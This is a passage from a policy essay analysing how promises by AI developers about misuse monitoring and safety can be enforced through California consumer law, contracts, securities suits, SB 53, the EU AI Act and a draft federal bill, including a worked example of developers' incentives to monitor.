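Getting a company's records may be the hard part of enforcement. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even a prosecutor with subpoena power may see little more than what is already public.

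California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, along with repayment, surrender of profits and court orders. The fine depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the defendants would owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance. Judges have some freedom in how they count, so a company can't easily predict how much a false statement would cost.

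Private plaintiffs can use the same law, but only to seek court orders and the return of money. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The house buyer lost €30,000, but if her claim rests on a misleading promise, she would normally have to show that she relied on that promise. She had probably never heard of it.

Four advocacy groups are trying a broader argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), where they ask a California court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Much of their introduction consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% risk that things go "really, really badly". A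 company's lawyers could conclude from this that speaking candidly about risks exposes it to lawsuits.

### Contracts and government purchasing

A customer can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract. For example, a firm that sells an AI assistant for estate agents might ask for a fixed payment whenever the model's developer fails to review a reported account on time, so that it doesn't have to prove how much each late review cost it. But the developer's standard terms tend to limit what it pays, and a small firm usually has to accept those terms, though a large bank has a better chance of changing them.

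The 2026 accord is probably not a contract. The companies signed it, but the government gave them nothing definite in return, and American courts generally require an exchange.

A government that buys AI services is in a much stronger position because it can write the duty into the contract, refuse to pay, or switch suppliers. If a supplier knowingly makes a false claim for payment, for instance by certifying that it ran a monitor when it didn't, the US government can sue under the False Claims Act for up to three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can start these cases and keep part of any money recovered.

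The Justice Department has used this law against broken security promises. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed to pay $9 million to settle a case brought by a former employee, who alleged that it had misrepresented how well it followed the cybersecurity rules in its federal contracts. The employee's role is encouraging for misuse monitoring, because the staff who run a monitor are the people most likely to know that it isn't working.

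A purchasing contract normally covers only what the government buys, but fraudsters use the consumer product. To reach them, the contract would have to set conditions for the supplier's whole service, and the agency would pay more, partly to protect people who aren't its customers. That protection seems reasonable for a government to buy, but the government may still hesitate to drop a supplier whose model it depends on.

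### Investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which exposed it to fraud suits from shareholders that its private rivals mostly avoid. Investors in a private company can also sue for fraud, but there are fewer of them and they can ask more questions before they buy. OpenAI has put off its own public share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

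Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, without proving that the company knew it was false. Suppose the registration statement said that a monitor checked every request, when it checked half. An investor who paid $80 a share and sold at $60 after the truth came out could claim up to $20 a share. Claims on ten million such shares could reach $200 million. The company would owe less if it showed that the price had fallen for other reasons.

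For statements after the sale, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. This rule is harder to use because investors have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on the statement, and that the truth coming out caused their loss.

The most relevant precedent again involves Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as a possibility when it knew it had already happened. A developer that warns investors that criminals "could" misuse its model, while its staff are closing thousands of fraudulent accounts, might be making the same mistake.

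Broad warnings give a company some protection. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its shareholders can hardly claim they weren't warned. But such a warning would not excuse a false statement about a particular safeguard.

Shareholders can recover only their own losses. If an AI company's broken promise lets fraudsters take €2 million from bank customers but the company's share price doesn't move, its investors have no claim. They may even gain for a while from the money the company saves on monitoring.

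### How SB 53 takes over a company's framework

A developer can violate California's SB 53 without misleading anyone. The law applies to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This makes it mandatory for them to publish the kind of framework that companies had volunteered to publish in Seoul.

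The law prescribes ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer decides what to promise on each. Ziosi describes this as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify them.

A large developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. A separate ban covers false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Neither ban applies to reasonable statements made in good faith.

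Before passing the bill, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A developer could owe more for many violations, but the penalty for any single one is unlikely to strain its finances.

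A developer can also change its promises. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so it could weaken a safeguard and not announce it for up to 30 days. This is still better than with usage policies, which a company can rewrite without giving a reason.

SB 53 does little about everyday misuse. If a developer added a paragraph about bank fraud to its framework, the attorney general might not be able to enforce that paragraph, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

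California does not appear to have used the SB 53 penalty yet. When it subpoenaed OpenAI in September, the state said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But it brought the November suit under the older unfair competition law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. These laws let the state seek repayment and an order to stop, and it can claim broadly that the public was misled without matching each failure to a line in a framework.

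### The EU's powers over a voluntary code

The EU's Code of Practice is only one way to comply with the AI Act, so the Commission can't fine a developer just for departing from the Code. A developer that departs from it has to show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them by article. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

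The Commission can learn of a broken promise even if the company doesn't admit it. It has opened one channel for complaints from the public, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. If a developer ignored a deployer's reports of fraud, the deployer could at least tell the Commission, which has the power to ask about it.

So far the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that it had asked companies about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews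 report, adds that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Being able to follow up with a formal request is a small advantage over a voluntary scheme, in which usually nothing more happens after a company gives an insufficient answer.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents behind those two requests. The OpenAI incident happened during testing, and many of the Act's duties concern models that a company has put on the market. Misuse by customers would raise less doubt on this point, because customers can only misuse a model they can get. The strictest duties would still apply only if the misuse amounted to a systemic risk.

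Staff capacity may matter more than legal doubts. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those staff could investigate a few developers thoroughly but could hardly check every signatory's monitoring each year.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could replace some of these routes. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

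The power to block a model would go beyond SB 53, which relies on fines. It would be narrower than the Commission's power, because the Commission can order a restriction itself, leaving the company to challenge it in court. Neither power would help much if a company broke a promise to look for bank fraud, because no judge would consider that an imminent catastrophe.

For promises about misuse, the more important part of the draft would override some state laws. If those included SB 53, large developers might no longer have to follow their published frameworks, unless Congress added a similar duty. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Whether the final text preserves general consumer laws, such as the one California is using against OpenAI, could matter more than anything the bill adds.

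### Three sentences put to the test

The wording of a promise largely determines which routes are open. Three examples show how much it matters:

- **The G7 code, Action 2:** organisations should identify and mitigate "patterns of misuse" after deployment, "where appropriate".
- **The 2026 accord, third layer:** an independent external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating as intended.
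- **OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card:** fast classifiers check every conversation for topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

The third comes from a system card because usage policies mostly list what users may not do and contain few promises by the company. Anthropic's says only that the company "may" restrict an account.

| Sentence | Consumer law | SB 53 | Investor suit |
|---|---|---|---|
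| Action 2 | Very weak, unless the company did nothing at all | No | Very weak |
| Accord | Possible, and stronger if the company falsely says it has an auditor | Only if the framework or a related statement includes it | Possible if the company repeats it to investors |
| System card | Strong if the records contradict it | Strong, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable | Strong if the company repeats it to investors |

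Take the developer that closed three of forty accounts impersonating a bank. If the FTC accused it of falsely claiming to follow Action 2, the developer would reply that it had done what was appropriate. Courts often dismiss claims this vague as puffery, which is sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had endorsed the code while doing no monitoring, because the endorsement would be misleading on almost any reading.

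The accord's promise to hire an auditor by a deadline is much easier to check, but missing the deadline doesn't prove that a company misled anyone when it signed. The FTC could still bring a case, since it has treated broken promises as deceptive before. Its case would be far simpler if the company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor.

OpenAI's sentence describes what happens now, so logs can prove it wrong. Suppose the classifiers skipped a tenth of all conversations for a month. The FTC could compare the claim with the logs. California could also use SB 53, because the sentence describes how OpenAI manages risks that could be catastrophic. OpenAI might answer that the sentence was true when published and that the fault came later. A prosecutor would then ask when OpenAI found out and whether it corrected the claim. A developer could set a deadline in advance by promising to publish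 a correction within, say, ten days of discovering a fault.

The sentence that would best support a case covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The sentence about misuse in general would support almost no case.

### Would companies promise less?

Lawyers who read that comparison might advise a developer to write more sentences like Action 2. If specific promises lead to lawsuits and vague ones don't, a careful company will make its promises vaguer or stop making them. There are already some signs of this, such as the White House's statement that each company "will aim to" have its board review compliance with the accord. We can't tell whether fear of liability explains that wording, since people also write vaguely when they haven't agreed on anything.

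A more serious worry is that companies will avoid looking for misuse. If a developer checks its traffic carefully but is slow to act on a fraudster it finds, his victims can use its records in court, while a developer that never checks can honestly say it knew nothing about him. The same problem arises with threats of violence, where the families suing OpenAI rely on its staff having read the conversations.

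Early internet companies also risked more liability if they screened what users posted. In 1991 an American court held that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory publication on its service, because CompuServe had not reviewed it. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because it did screen its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

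An example shows how strong the incentive not to monitor could be. Suppose that, without monitoring, fraudsters would use a model to take €30,000 from each of 1,000 people. Each victim would have a 1% chance of winning compensation, because almost none could show that the developer knew. By spending €200,000 on monitoring, the developer would prevent 900 of the frauds, but each of the other 100 victims would have a 20% chance of winning because they could use the developer's own files as evidence.

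| Rule | Developer's cost if it monitors | Developer's cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | €800,000 | €300,000 |
| Protection for good-faith monitoring | €350,000 | €300,000 |
| Protection, and a €100,000 fine for not monitoring | €350,000 | €400,000 |

Under ordinary liability, monitoring saves the public €27 million but costs the developer an extra €500,000. In the second row, a developer that reviewed its flags on time gets some legal protection, which reduces each remaining victim's chance of a successful claim from 20% to 5%. That removes most of the developer's extra cost, but not monitoring is still slightly cheaper. A fine of more than €50,000 for not monitoring would then make monitoring the cheaper choice. Without the legal protection, the fine would have to exceed €500,000.

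These figures are invented, and real developers have other reasons to monitor, such as their reputation. But the example suggests that protection and penalties work better together. Protection alone leaves the developer paying for monitoring, and a penalty alone has to be large enough to outweigh the extra lawsuits.

Protecting developers also reduces what victims can recover. In the second row, victims of fraud that the developer missed recover a quarter of what they would have recovered before. A legislature could limit this loss by protecting only a developer that kept its records, met its deadlines and acted on the misuse it confirmed. A developer whose reviewers identified a fraudster but left the account open for a month should not be able to use good faith as a defence.

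Section 230 probably does not already give AI developers this protection, because Congress wrote it for services that carry other people's words, and a model generates new text. Developers who want protection for monitoring would probably need a new law, so legislators could offer them that protection in return for a duty to monitor.

A minimum duty in law also partly addresses vague promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish something on all ten subjects, but the developer can still write a weak framework, so a duty to publish needs some minimum content. For misuse, that could cover the share of requests a monitor checks and the time allowed to review a serious flag. A company could promise more than the minimum, and a legislature might treat honest failures to meet those extra promises more leniently, so that companies don't regret making them.

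A penalty for failing to monitor for misuse is only as effective as its definition of monitoring. A developer could run a cheap classifier that flags almost nothing and claim to have monitored every request. The regulator would have to measure how much misuse the monitor misses, and fine the developer if it misses far more than a reasonable monitor would. That takes skilled staff, and the EU's evaluation unit began with very few.
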